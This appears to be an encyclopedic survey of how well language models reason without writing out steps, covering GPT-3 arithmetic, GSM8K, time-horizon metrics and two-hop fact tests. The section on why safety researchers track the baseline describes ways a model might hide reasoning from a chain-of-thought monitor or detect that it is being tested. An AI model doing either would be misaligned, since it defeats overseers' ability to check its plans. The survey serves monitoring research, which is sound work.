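# How well AI models reason without writing their reasoning down, from GPT-3 to 2026

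## What it means to answer without written reasoning, and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that answers a question by continuing its text, one small piece at a time. Such models do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call those steps the model's chain of thought (CoT). No-CoT performance is how well a model does when it must answer at once, without writing those steps. Some authors call reasoning without written steps "latent" reasoning, and *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses the word in this sense.

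For years, researchers used the no-CoT score mainly as a baseline to show how much written reasoning helps. They began studying it in its own right once developers started to rely on reading a model's chain of thought as a safety check, because that check covers only what the model writes down.

### Tokens, layers and written steps

Models read and write text as tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. To produce each token, the network runs once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, passes those lists through a stack of layers that transform them, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, developers fix the number of layers when they build the network, so each forward pass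 uses the same number of layers however hard the question is.

Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, whether at the current position in the text or at earlier ones. If an intermediate result first appears at layer 60 of an 80-layer network, only the remaining 20 layers can build on it. But if the model writes that result down, it becomes part of the input, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer.

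The question "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" takes two steps to answer. A model that may write out its reasoning first writes that Tesla died at 86, and a later pass, with "86" in its input, only has to recall that element 86 is radon. A model that must answer at once has to find the age in its lower layers, carry it in its internal numbers, and still have layers left that can look up the element.

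*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes how information flows through a transformer. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. Any long enough chain of serial steps, where each step needs the result of the one before, must therefore pass through the text at some point. The paper also cites a theoretical result that a transformer with a chain of thought is strictly more powerful than the same design without one.

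The argument establishes that a limit exists, but not how high it is. A layer can do many computations in parallel, so a problem that looks long to a person may need only a few dependent steps, and training may teach a network to do more in each layer. One way to study the limit is to examine the model's design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which adapts an idea from Google DeepMind, defines a measure based on the longest path of computation that avoids any "interpretable bottleneck" such as written tokens. Recurrent depth, running the same layers more than once per token, lengthens that path. But an untrained network has as much depth as a trained one of the same design and can't answer anything, so finding out what a model does with its depth requires testing it on questions.

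### Three conditions that people confuse

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train most leading models to write a long chain of thought before they reply. With this reasoning mode on, a model may write thousands of tokens while working on a problem, often in separate text that the user can't see.

Many models let the user switch reasoning mode off, but the resulting score usually isn't a no-CoT score, because the model can still write out its reasoning in the answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it may reply that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. It has then written two intermediate results and read both back before giving the total. This is chain of thought in its original sense. Before reasoning models existed, researchers got it by prompting ordinary models to think out loud.

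In the no-CoT condition, the model replies "408" with nothing before it. Only this condition tests what the model's layers can compute without written reasoning. Published comparisons of "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions of a model tend to understate how much written reasoning contributes, because both versions may have written some.

The distinction between answering with and without written reasoning is slightly less clear when answers are long. An answer of several tokens takes several forward passes, and the early part of a program or an essay can contain work that the later part uses. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, test single-token answers, longer outputs and tasks that run over several turns, and block reasoning tokens before the answer in all of them. Single-token answers are the cleaner test of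 what one forward pass can do.

### Making a model answer at once

The simplest way to get a model to answer without written reasoning is to tell it to. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to "Emit the final answer on your very first token," and the question asked for exactly one word. Models do not always comply with such instructions, so testers add other constraints. They can place several example questions before the real one, each followed by a bare answer, so that the natural continuation is another bare answer. They can also prefill the reply, which means writing its opening, such as the word "Answer:", and having the model continue from there. Prefilling is hard to evade, but not every developer's interface allows it. Testers can also cap the length of the output or require a format that has a field for the answer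 and no room for anything else. Ward and colleagues combined format constraints of this sort with prompts written for each benchmark.

All of these act only on the visible reply. If a model reasons in a separate stretch of text that the developer withholds, a one-word answer may follow a thousand words of reasoning. The tester then has to rely on the count of reasoning tokens that the developer's programming interface returns with each reply. Subramani collected 540 replies from Astra and as many from an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the count was zero for every one. Subramani also points out that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which would be odd if it were reasoning in hidden text. This is sensible indirect evidence, though the count itself comes from the company that sells the model. Subramani adds that it may be hard to get Anthropic's Claude models not to reason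 at all. Where that is so, a tester has to leave the model out or accept a score that is hard to interpret, and either choice weakens comparisons between developers.

Scores are probably often too low as well. A model that has learned to think first is rarely made to answer without doing so, and it may do worse than its layers would permit. Ward and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound partly for this reason. Better prompting might raise the scores, and filler tokens (contentless text, such as counting, placed before the answer) do raise them for some models. Their second reason is that a model could learn to hide its working inside innocent-looking output, which would let it reason further than the no-CoT figure suggests without readers noticing.

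Contamination, which means that test questions or their answers appeared in the model's training data, can inflate a score. It affects every kind of benchmark, but no-CoT tests are especially vulnerable because a single forward pass is good at recalling stored answers, and with no written working to inspect, a remembered answer looks the same as one the model worked out. Testers can check for contamination by sorting the problems by difficulty. A model that solves problems should fail more often as they get harder, so if it does about equally well on easy and hard ones, memory is the more likely explanation. A question that leaked without its answer inflates the score less than one that leaked with it.

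Where feasible, it is better to keep test questions out of training data in the first place. Subramani made up many of the questions for the Astra test, and Ward and colleagues keep their datasets off the public internet. Neither step stops a model's ordinary knowledge from affecting its score. Some of Ward and colleagues' benchmarks include factual recall questions, and the team acknowledges that its headline number measures reasoning imperfectly.

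### The 50% time horizon

Percentage scores on different tests are hard to compare, because scoring 40% on olympiad problems is harder than scoring 40% on school word problems. And once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer measure progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a common scale that expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

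To find it, testers collect problems with known human solving times, record which ones the model gets right, and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of solving a problem, t is the time a human takes to solve it, h is the model's horizon, and b is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. Both h and b are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half, so h is called the 50% horizon. The formula uses logarithms because difficulty seems to depend more on the ratio between solving times than on the difference in minutes. With base 2, one unit is a doubling of time; a different base would only rescale b.

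Suppose a model has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and a slope of 1. On problems that take people 1.75 minutes, half the horizon, the bracket is 1 and the model succeeds about 73% of the time. On 7-minute problems it succeeds about 27% of the time, and on 14-minute problems about 12%. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by 2.7. Success therefore falls gradually, and the model solves some problems four times as long as its horizon and fails some that are half as long. Its 80% horizon, the problem length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 80 seconds. Real slopes can be gentler. The 80% horizons of METR's software agents are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope between roughly 0.5 and 0.7.

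The horizon is measured in the time a person would need to answer. A model that answers at once may take a second or less, and a horizon of 3.5 minutes does not mean that it does what a person does in that time. The model may also fail questions that would take a person less time, because the fit averages over kinds of problem. Astra failed some chained factual questions that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts would answer in under two minutes.

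Human times depend a lot on who is being timed. Kwa and colleagues had maintainers and outside contractors fix the same issues in the maintainers' code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The human times used in no-CoT work are often less reliable than these. Ward and colleagues had recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and for the rest used estimates from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, which was given examples of real human times. As a cross-check, they computed a reasoning-token horizon, which replaces human time with the number of reasoning tokens a reference model needs to solve the problem.

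Guessing is a smaller problem. The curve falls towards zero on very long problems, but a model that guesses among four options will still be right about a quarter of the time. Kwa and colleagues could ignore this because it affected only their two weakest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. It could matter more in no-CoT tests with multiple-choice questions, where low scores are common.

Testers can fit a trend to the horizons of a series of models against their release dates. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double on that trend.

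### Three measures of the gap

The most familiar measure of the gap between no-CoT and with-CoT performance is the difference in percentage points on one test. Another is the ratio of the two time horizons. A third is the difference in growth rates, or how many more times a year the with-CoT horizon doubles than the no-CoT horizon. The gap can grow by one measure but not by another, as the invented figures below show. Those figures assume a slope of 1 throughout and a test made up entirely of problems that take people four minutes.

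| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT horizon | 1 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| With-CoT horizon | 16 min | 64 min | 192 min |
| No-CoT score | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| With-CoT score | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| Gap in percentage points | 76 | 71 | 50 |
| Ratio of horizons | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Extra with-CoT doublings since the previous year | – | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Over two years, the gap between test scores with and without CoT falls from 76 points to 50, while the ratio of the with-CoT horizon to the no-CoT horizon triples. The score gap narrows because the with-CoT score is so close to its maximum that further gains no longer show. Test scores alone therefore give the false impression that unwritten reasoning is catching up. The with-CoT horizon is still growing faster than the no-CoT horizon, though the difference in growth rates is smaller than before.

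On a test of 64-minute problems, the gap for the same models goes from 12 to 49 to 81 percentage points. Only the choice of questions has changed. Percentage points are still the most direct record of results on a given test, and they don't require human timings, but a trend in them is hard to interpret when either score is close to 0 or 100.

The other two measures, the ratio of the horizons and the difference in their growth rates, are mathematically related. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the horizons, so it changes at a rate equal to the difference in growth rates. The ratio keeps rising as long as the difference in growth rates is positive, even if that difference is shrinking, as it is in the third year of the table.

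Using a ratio also assumes that a doubling means about the same at every length, and there is evidence against this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's measurements on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. It is unknown whether short mathematics or trivia questions behave the same way. If they do, a no-CoT horizon of a few minutes is at the edge of this flat range, where a modest gain in ability could add many minutes to the horizon. Growth rates have the same problem, and the two trends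 may also come from different sets of tasks, such as short questions for no-CoT and long software projects for with-CoT.

### Why safety researchers track the baseline

Interest in the no-CoT baseline comes largely from an inference Korbak and colleagues drew from the layer argument. If a task needs a long enough run of dependent steps, a transformer has to use its written text as working memory, and by default people can understand that text. An automated monitor that reads the chain of thought would then have something to find whenever a model planned anything elaborate. The no-CoT score estimates how much a model can do before it needs to write. It doesn't measure how much a model writes in practice, and models often write out reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that some harmful actions may need little reasoning, that the text can look benign while the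 incriminating part stays inside the network, and that their argument covers fewer tasks as unwritten reasoning improves. They therefore called for direct tests of how well models reason without text, and asked developers to publish results on monitorability. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, uses no-CoT capability as one of two proxies for monitorability and calls both imperfect. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both Korbak's co-authors on the 2025 paper, were on opposite sides of a public argument about Astra in September 2026. How much unwritten reasoning is too much depends on what a model would use it for. Ward and colleagues suggest that reasoning that would take a human three minutes might be enough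 to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little to work out a long-term plan for gaining power.

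## Word problems and arithmetic in the GPT-3 and PaLM era, 2020 to 2022

The trend starts with the early no-CoT scores, although every model behind them is now obsolete. The idea that making a model bigger does little for answers it gives without written steps also comes from these scores. Measurement was simpler then because models had no hidden reasoning mode, so a tester who got a bare answer knew that the model had written no reasoning before it.

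### What GPT-3 could add and multiply

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The largest version has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers at the time usually compared models by parameter count. The paper includes a small set of arithmetic questions in ordinary language, for which the model had no special training.

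| Task | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), correct |
|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 100% |
| 2-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| 3-digit addition | 80.2% |
| 3-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| 4-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| 5-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 29.2% |

Accuracy drops quickly as the numbers get longer. One likely reason is that a model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. In 4,587 + 3,416 = 8,003, the leading 8 depends on a carry that starts in the last column and passes through the two in between. A model that answers at once has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. *Show Your Work* (2021) tested this on models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained to write out the column-by-column working could add, while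 those trained to give only the answer failed even at the largest size.

Some of GPT-3's success may have come from memory. It correctly gave 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321, a sum that probably appears often online. According to *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), it also gave 99999999 for 12345678 + 8765432, where the correct answer is 21111110. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models' accuracy in arithmetic closely tracks how often the numbers occur in text. Memory is a less convincing explanation for the three-digit sums, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and GPT-3 is unlikely to have seen most of them added up.

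Smaller versions of GPT-3 were far worse. On three-digit addition, those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used this as an example of a specific ability that appears abruptly while general performance improves smoothly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called such abilities "emergent", meaning that models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above it afterward.

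Part of the jump comes from the scoring, because a sum counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q³. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%, which is a much more gradual rise. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already found that a finer measure, based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, improves smoothly with model size. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued more generally in 2023 that emergent jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. A model can therefore improve for a long time on a no-CoT test before its score rises above zero.

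### One word problem, operation by operation

Word problems require reading and planning as well as arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced the best-known collection, GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school problems that people wrote from scratch. Each takes 2 to 8 steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

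In one example problem, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. She got 68 gallons yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn?

1. 68 − 18 = 50 gallons this morning
2. 68 + 82 = 150 gallons yesterday
3. 150 + 50 = 200 gallons altogether
4. 200 − 24 = 176 gallons sold
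5. 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars

That makes five operations. The first two are independent, so a network can do them in parallel, but each of the other three needs an earlier result. The longest chain has four operations. A model that answers immediately has to hold 50, 150, 200 and 176 internally and finish the multiplication before it starts to write "616". It also has to ignore "twice a day" and subtract the 18 from the morning figure.

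This counts the operations in the written method, but a network may have shortcuts. If one layer could add and subtract several numbers at once, the first four operations would become one, leaving two in sequence. The multiplication alone would still have been hard for GPT-3, which got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right even when they weren't part of a word problem.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its solutions and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer. The model used a calculator when it wrote out solutions, so writing the steps probably accounts for somewhat less than the full difference.

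A model that solved every GSM8K problem correctly would score slightly below 100%, because some of the reference answers are wrong. In another example that Cobbe and colleagues printed, six people drink a total of 22 sodas out of 36, which leaves 14, but the official answer is 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them.

### The same models with and without steps

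Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two conditions without training the models. They placed eight example problems before each GSM8K question, with only the answer to each example in the no-CoT condition and a short worked solution in the with-CoT condition. The models included Google's PaLM and later versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The sizes given for the GPT-3 models are Wei and colleagues' best guess.

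| Model | Parameters | No-CoT | With-CoT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

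Writing out steps made the small models slightly worse, because their reasoning was fluent but illogical. It roughly tripled the large models' scores. From the smallest PaLM model to the largest, the score rose by 13 points without written steps and by 53 points with them.

PaLM's no-CoT performance on GSM8K grew slowly but steadily with model size, as far as three points can show, so Wei and colleagues' description of the curve on tasks like this as flat is a little too strong. Each roughly eightfold increase in size doubled the odds of a correct no-CoT answer, from about 1 to 19 for the smallest model to 1 to 9 for the middle one and 1 to 4.6 for the largest. If that trend had continued, a model would have needed to be about a hundred times the size of the largest PaLM to score 50% without CoT. With CoT, the odds rose tenfold over the first increase in size and threefold over the second.

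On easier problems, larger models did much better without CoT. On word problems that need a single operation, the three PaLM models scored 42%, 88% and 94% without CoT, and writing out steps did not improve the largest model's score. On MultiArith, a set of problems with several operations, the no-CoT scores were 4%, 7% and 42%, so most of the gain came with the last increase in size. Size helped little on an artificial task, joining the last letters of two names, where the no-CoT scores were 2.6%, 6.8% and 7.6%, while the largest PaLM got about 99% with steps. How much size helped therefore depended on the task and on how capable the models already were when testing began.

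Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered, using LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters. It scored 6.5% without steps and 14.3% with them. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer. So this model improved only when it could read useful intermediate results before answering, and extra tokens alone did not help.

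### One added sentence

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested models without the eight worked examples, adding only "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the testers then fed that text back with a phrase asking for the final number. The large GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues had used improved from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith. The largest PaLM improved from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The added sentence contains no mathematics, so the models must already have been able to work in steps without learning the method from the examples, but the usual prompts had not brought this out.

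No-CoT scores in the experiment also depended on the prompt. The same GPT-3 model scored 10.4% or 12.5% with no examples, depending on the phrase used to request the answer, and 15.6% with examples. Small differences between no-CoT scores from different papers therefore mean little.

Writing out steps did not help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the added sentence lowered the GPT-3 model's score from 68.8% to 64.6%. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that steps helped later models mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On one commonsense test, GPT-4o scored 81.5% without steps and 81.9% with them.

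### What researchers concluded at the time

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought can turn a flat scaling curve into a steep one, and that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. On this view, a low no-CoT score reflected the prompt more than the model's ability. Their paper showed that no-CoT answers to multi-step problems improved slowly with size in the models of 2022, but it did not establish a ceiling. It also left open how much further reasoning would improve with size. In the same year, other researchers began to measure a related shortfall, the compositionality gap, on questions that require combining two facts.

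Forecasts based on model size alone proved unreliable, even for written reasoning. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own results and estimated that a model trained on GSM8K, writing out its solutions and using a calculator, would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. A year later, PaLM solved 74.4% with 540 billion parameters by writing many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer, according to a figure cited by Kojima and colleagues.

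### The same test on later models

No-CoT scores on GSM8K have risen well above those of 2022.

| Model | Released | No-CoT | With-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2022 | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 13.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2024 | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2024 | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 53.3% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 64.6% | 95.8% |

The GPT-4o and Claude figures come from Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*. The no-CoT answers averaged 1.1 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written working. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested the open-weight Llama and Qwen models on 800 problems. The models were told to answer directly but could write up to 32 tokens, which leaves room for some working if a model ignores the instruction. Even very short working helps a lot. Xu and colleagues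 found that GPT-4o and Claude solved 91% of the problems when they wrote about 40 tokens of it.

If the Qwen scores are roughly right, Qwen-2.5-7B beat the largest PaLM without CoT, using about a seventieth of its parameters, so parameter count was a poor predictor of later models' no-CoT accuracy. Better training could explain this, and so could contamination, since GSM8K and its answers have been public since 2021. In Kurtulush's results, the models' no-CoT accuracy fell steadily as problems required more dependent steps, while their accuracy with CoT hardly changed, which is some evidence that they weren't answering purely from memory. Nobody appears to have published the same check for GPT-4o or Claude.

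No-CoT scores on GSM8K are hard to find for leading models released in 2025 or 2026. By 2024, models that wrote out their steps had nearly reached the maximum score, and later no-CoT work turned to harder material such as competition mathematics. One 2026 paper, *Answer First, Reason Later*, reports 45.7% on 247 GSM8K questions, but that score can't extend the trend for standard transformers because it comes from a diffusion language model, which refines its text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

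*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives newer figures for plain arithmetic. With reasoning set to minimal, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions and 14.2% of multiplications right. With reasoning at maximum, it got 98.4% and 97.8%. The model may still have written out steps in its replies at the minimal setting, so its true no-CoT scores could be lower. These percentages are also not comparable with GPT-3's, because the scoring covers the first 15 significant digits of each answer, which suggests much longer numbers than the two to five digits used in 2020.

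## Questions that chain two facts: tests from 2022 to 2024

Wrong answers to questions that chain two facts are easier to interpret than wrong answers to word problems, which could come from misreading, bad planning or bad arithmetic. The tester can ask about each fact separately, confirm that the model knows both, and then see whether it can combine them without writing out any steps. Between 2022 and 2024, such tests led some researchers to suspect that language models were fundamentally unable to do this.

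### One question, two hops

The question "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, which country hosted the Summer Olympics?" combines two facts. Johansson was born in 1984, and Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics, so the answer is the United States. Retrieving each fact is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Johansson is the head entity and the United States is the answer entity. The year 1984 is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two facts. If the model can't write the year down, it has to be available early enough for later layers to use, as Tesla's age did in the earlier example.

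But a model can also get this question right without retrieving 1984. Many documents that mention Scarlett Johansson also mention the United States, so the model may have memorised the pair and give that answer regardless of the question. It may also ignore Johansson and guess the United States, which has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country. Researchers call both of these shortcuts. If the question were about Rihanna, who was born in 1988, the answer would be South Korea. Neither shortcut is as likely to produce that answer, so getting it right would be better evidence that the model had chained the two facts.

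### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They counted only the two-hop questions for which a model answered both single-hop questions correctly, and the gap is the share of those that it still got wrong:

gap = (both single hops right, two-hop question wrong) / (both single hops right)

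If a model can't correctly answer when Johansson was born, the Olympics question isn't counted, so the gap measures only failures to combine known facts.

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on question sets including Compositional Celebrities, which has 8,693 questions about facts such as the calling code of a celebrity's country or the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in a celebrity's birth year. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that single-hop accuracy rose faster with model size than two-hop accuracy, and that the gap did not shrink. Press and colleagues took this to mean that larger models had learned more facts without becoming correspondingly better at combining them.

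Two-hop accuracy can rise a lot while the gap stays the same. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 200 of 1,000 questions and answers 120 of those correctly. A large model knows both for 600 and answers 360 of those correctly. Two-hop accuracy triples, from 12% to 36%, but the gap is 40% for both models.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) concludes that the gap persists in modern models and that greater size brings diminishing returns. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion, but it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. These figures cover four tasks with 100 examples each, and only two of the tasks chain facts about the world. The other two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym and for a number plus 100, doubled.

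The mistakes models make hint at which hop fails. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports on three small models that recalled nearly every fact in 20 well-known chains but combined the facts correctly in only 11 to 14 of the chains, depending on the model and the wording. A typical error was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, which completes the first hop but not the second. The equivalent mistake on the Olympics question would be to answer "1984".

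### Measuring each hop inside the network

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues measured the two hops separately in three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types and examined the models' internal numbers instead of grading their answers.

For the Olympics question, the first-hop test takes the internal state at the end of "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and converts it into probabilities for the next token, as if the network had already reached its last layer. This roughly measures how strongly the state points to 1984. The testers then replace Johansson with Rihanna and measure again. If the model is retrieving the bridge entity, 1984, the state should point to it more strongly when the prompt names Johansson. A second version keeps the name and changes the relation, for example from the singer of a song to a plagiarist of it.

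In the second-hop test, the testers change the model's internal state slightly so that it points more strongly to 1984, then check whether the model's answer moves closer to the one it gives when asked directly about the 1984 Olympics. A model that was not making the hop would pass each test about half the time by chance.

| LLaMA-2 parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
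| First hop, name changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Each figure comes from the layer with the highest pass rate. The first hop improved with model size, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggested that this difference might explain why the gap Press and colleagues found had not shrunk. They wrote that the lack of improvement in the second hop might indicate a fundamental limitation in the architecture or in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They interpreted the results as showing that models chain facts internally, but that how often they do so depends heavily on the type of question. Up to 23% of the question types showed strong evidence of both hops, while the evidence across all types was moderate. They warned that their figures could be too low because they had tracked only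 one possible route through the network.

The second-hop test measures only whether the answer moved in the right direction, not how far. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore have answered more two-hop questions than the smaller ones, or used the bridge entity more effectively, even though the row is flat.

### Filtering out the shortcuts

Neither of these studies fully excluded shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (November 2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched a public training corpus and found that, for 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, the head entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. That figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the answers are rounded latitudes and longitudes, and small numbers appear in documents about anyone. Still, shortcuts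 raise two-hop scores, so the true compositionality gap of the GPT-3 models may have been larger than measured.

The team then built a stricter test called SOCRATES. They kept a question only if no document in a collection of about 4.8 billion contained both its head entity and its answer, a check the Olympics question would fail. They also removed questions about events held in the person's own country and questions whose bridge entity is easy to guess from a name, such as the country of the University of Washington. The final set has 7,232 questions.

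The testers caught guessing by asking each question again with the identifying details removed. One model correctly named Einstein as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921, the year Turid Balke was born. It also named Einstein when the prompt mentioned neither Balke nor a year, so the answer didn't count. Answers also didn't count if the model wrote the bridge entity first. Of the remaining questions for which the model knew both facts, the score is the share it answered correctly. This is roughly 100% minus the compositionality gap, so higher is better.

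The team tested 41 models, and these two did best:

| No-CoT score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity is a country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| All questions | 7.6% | 8.4% |

With CoT, GPT-4o scored 92.8% across all questions, and models' scores varied much less between questions involving countries and those involving years. Without CoT, the same model could do fairly well or fail almost completely, depending on which facts the testers chained.

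The overall scores are low because 6,975 of the questions, or 96%, have a year as the bridge entity, while only 166 have a country. Yang and colleagues point out that a test made up mostly of country questions would have given a much more favourable result. The country scores are good evidence that models can chain two facts, but they cover a narrow range of facts, since 123 of the 166 questions ask for a national anthem.

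Two further checks make it unlikely that hidden shortcuts explain the country scores or the successes in general. When the team also used Google Search to exclude country questions whose head entity and answer appeared together on the web, scores fell by only about 3% in relative terms. The second check used OLMo 7B, a small open model whose training data anyone can search. For 110 questions, OLMo could recall both facts at some point in training, and the head entity and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, a low rate but one that memorised pairs can't explain. In 12 of the 13 cases, it did so only after it had learned both single facts.

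Yang and colleagues hypothesized, but did not test, that models do better with countries because training text more often combines facts about them. They did find that the bridge entity appeared more often in Mistral 7B's internal state when it was a country than when it was a year. Larger models scored only slightly higher without CoT, with GPT-4o 6.7 points ahead of GPT-4o mini on questions whose facts both models knew. The team concluded that adding parameters alone would not improve this ability much. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" did not help either, and it scored 6.1%.

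### Teaching models invented facts

Filtering makes shortcuts unlikely but can't rule them out, because outsiders can't search the training data of a model like GPT-4o. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 pairs of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They taught these facts to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The two facts in a pair always appeared in separate training documents, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

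The models learned the single facts and, with CoT, could usually combine them. Without CoT, their accuracy was no better than chance. The team also checked the probabilities that Llama and another open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, assigned to answers. Both assigned about as much probability to the right answer as to a randomly chosen one.

Llama did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, answering some questions correctly without CoT. The same-document result is weak evidence of chaining, because Llama could have learned to link Russ directly to Showing, the same shortcut as linking Johansson to the United States.

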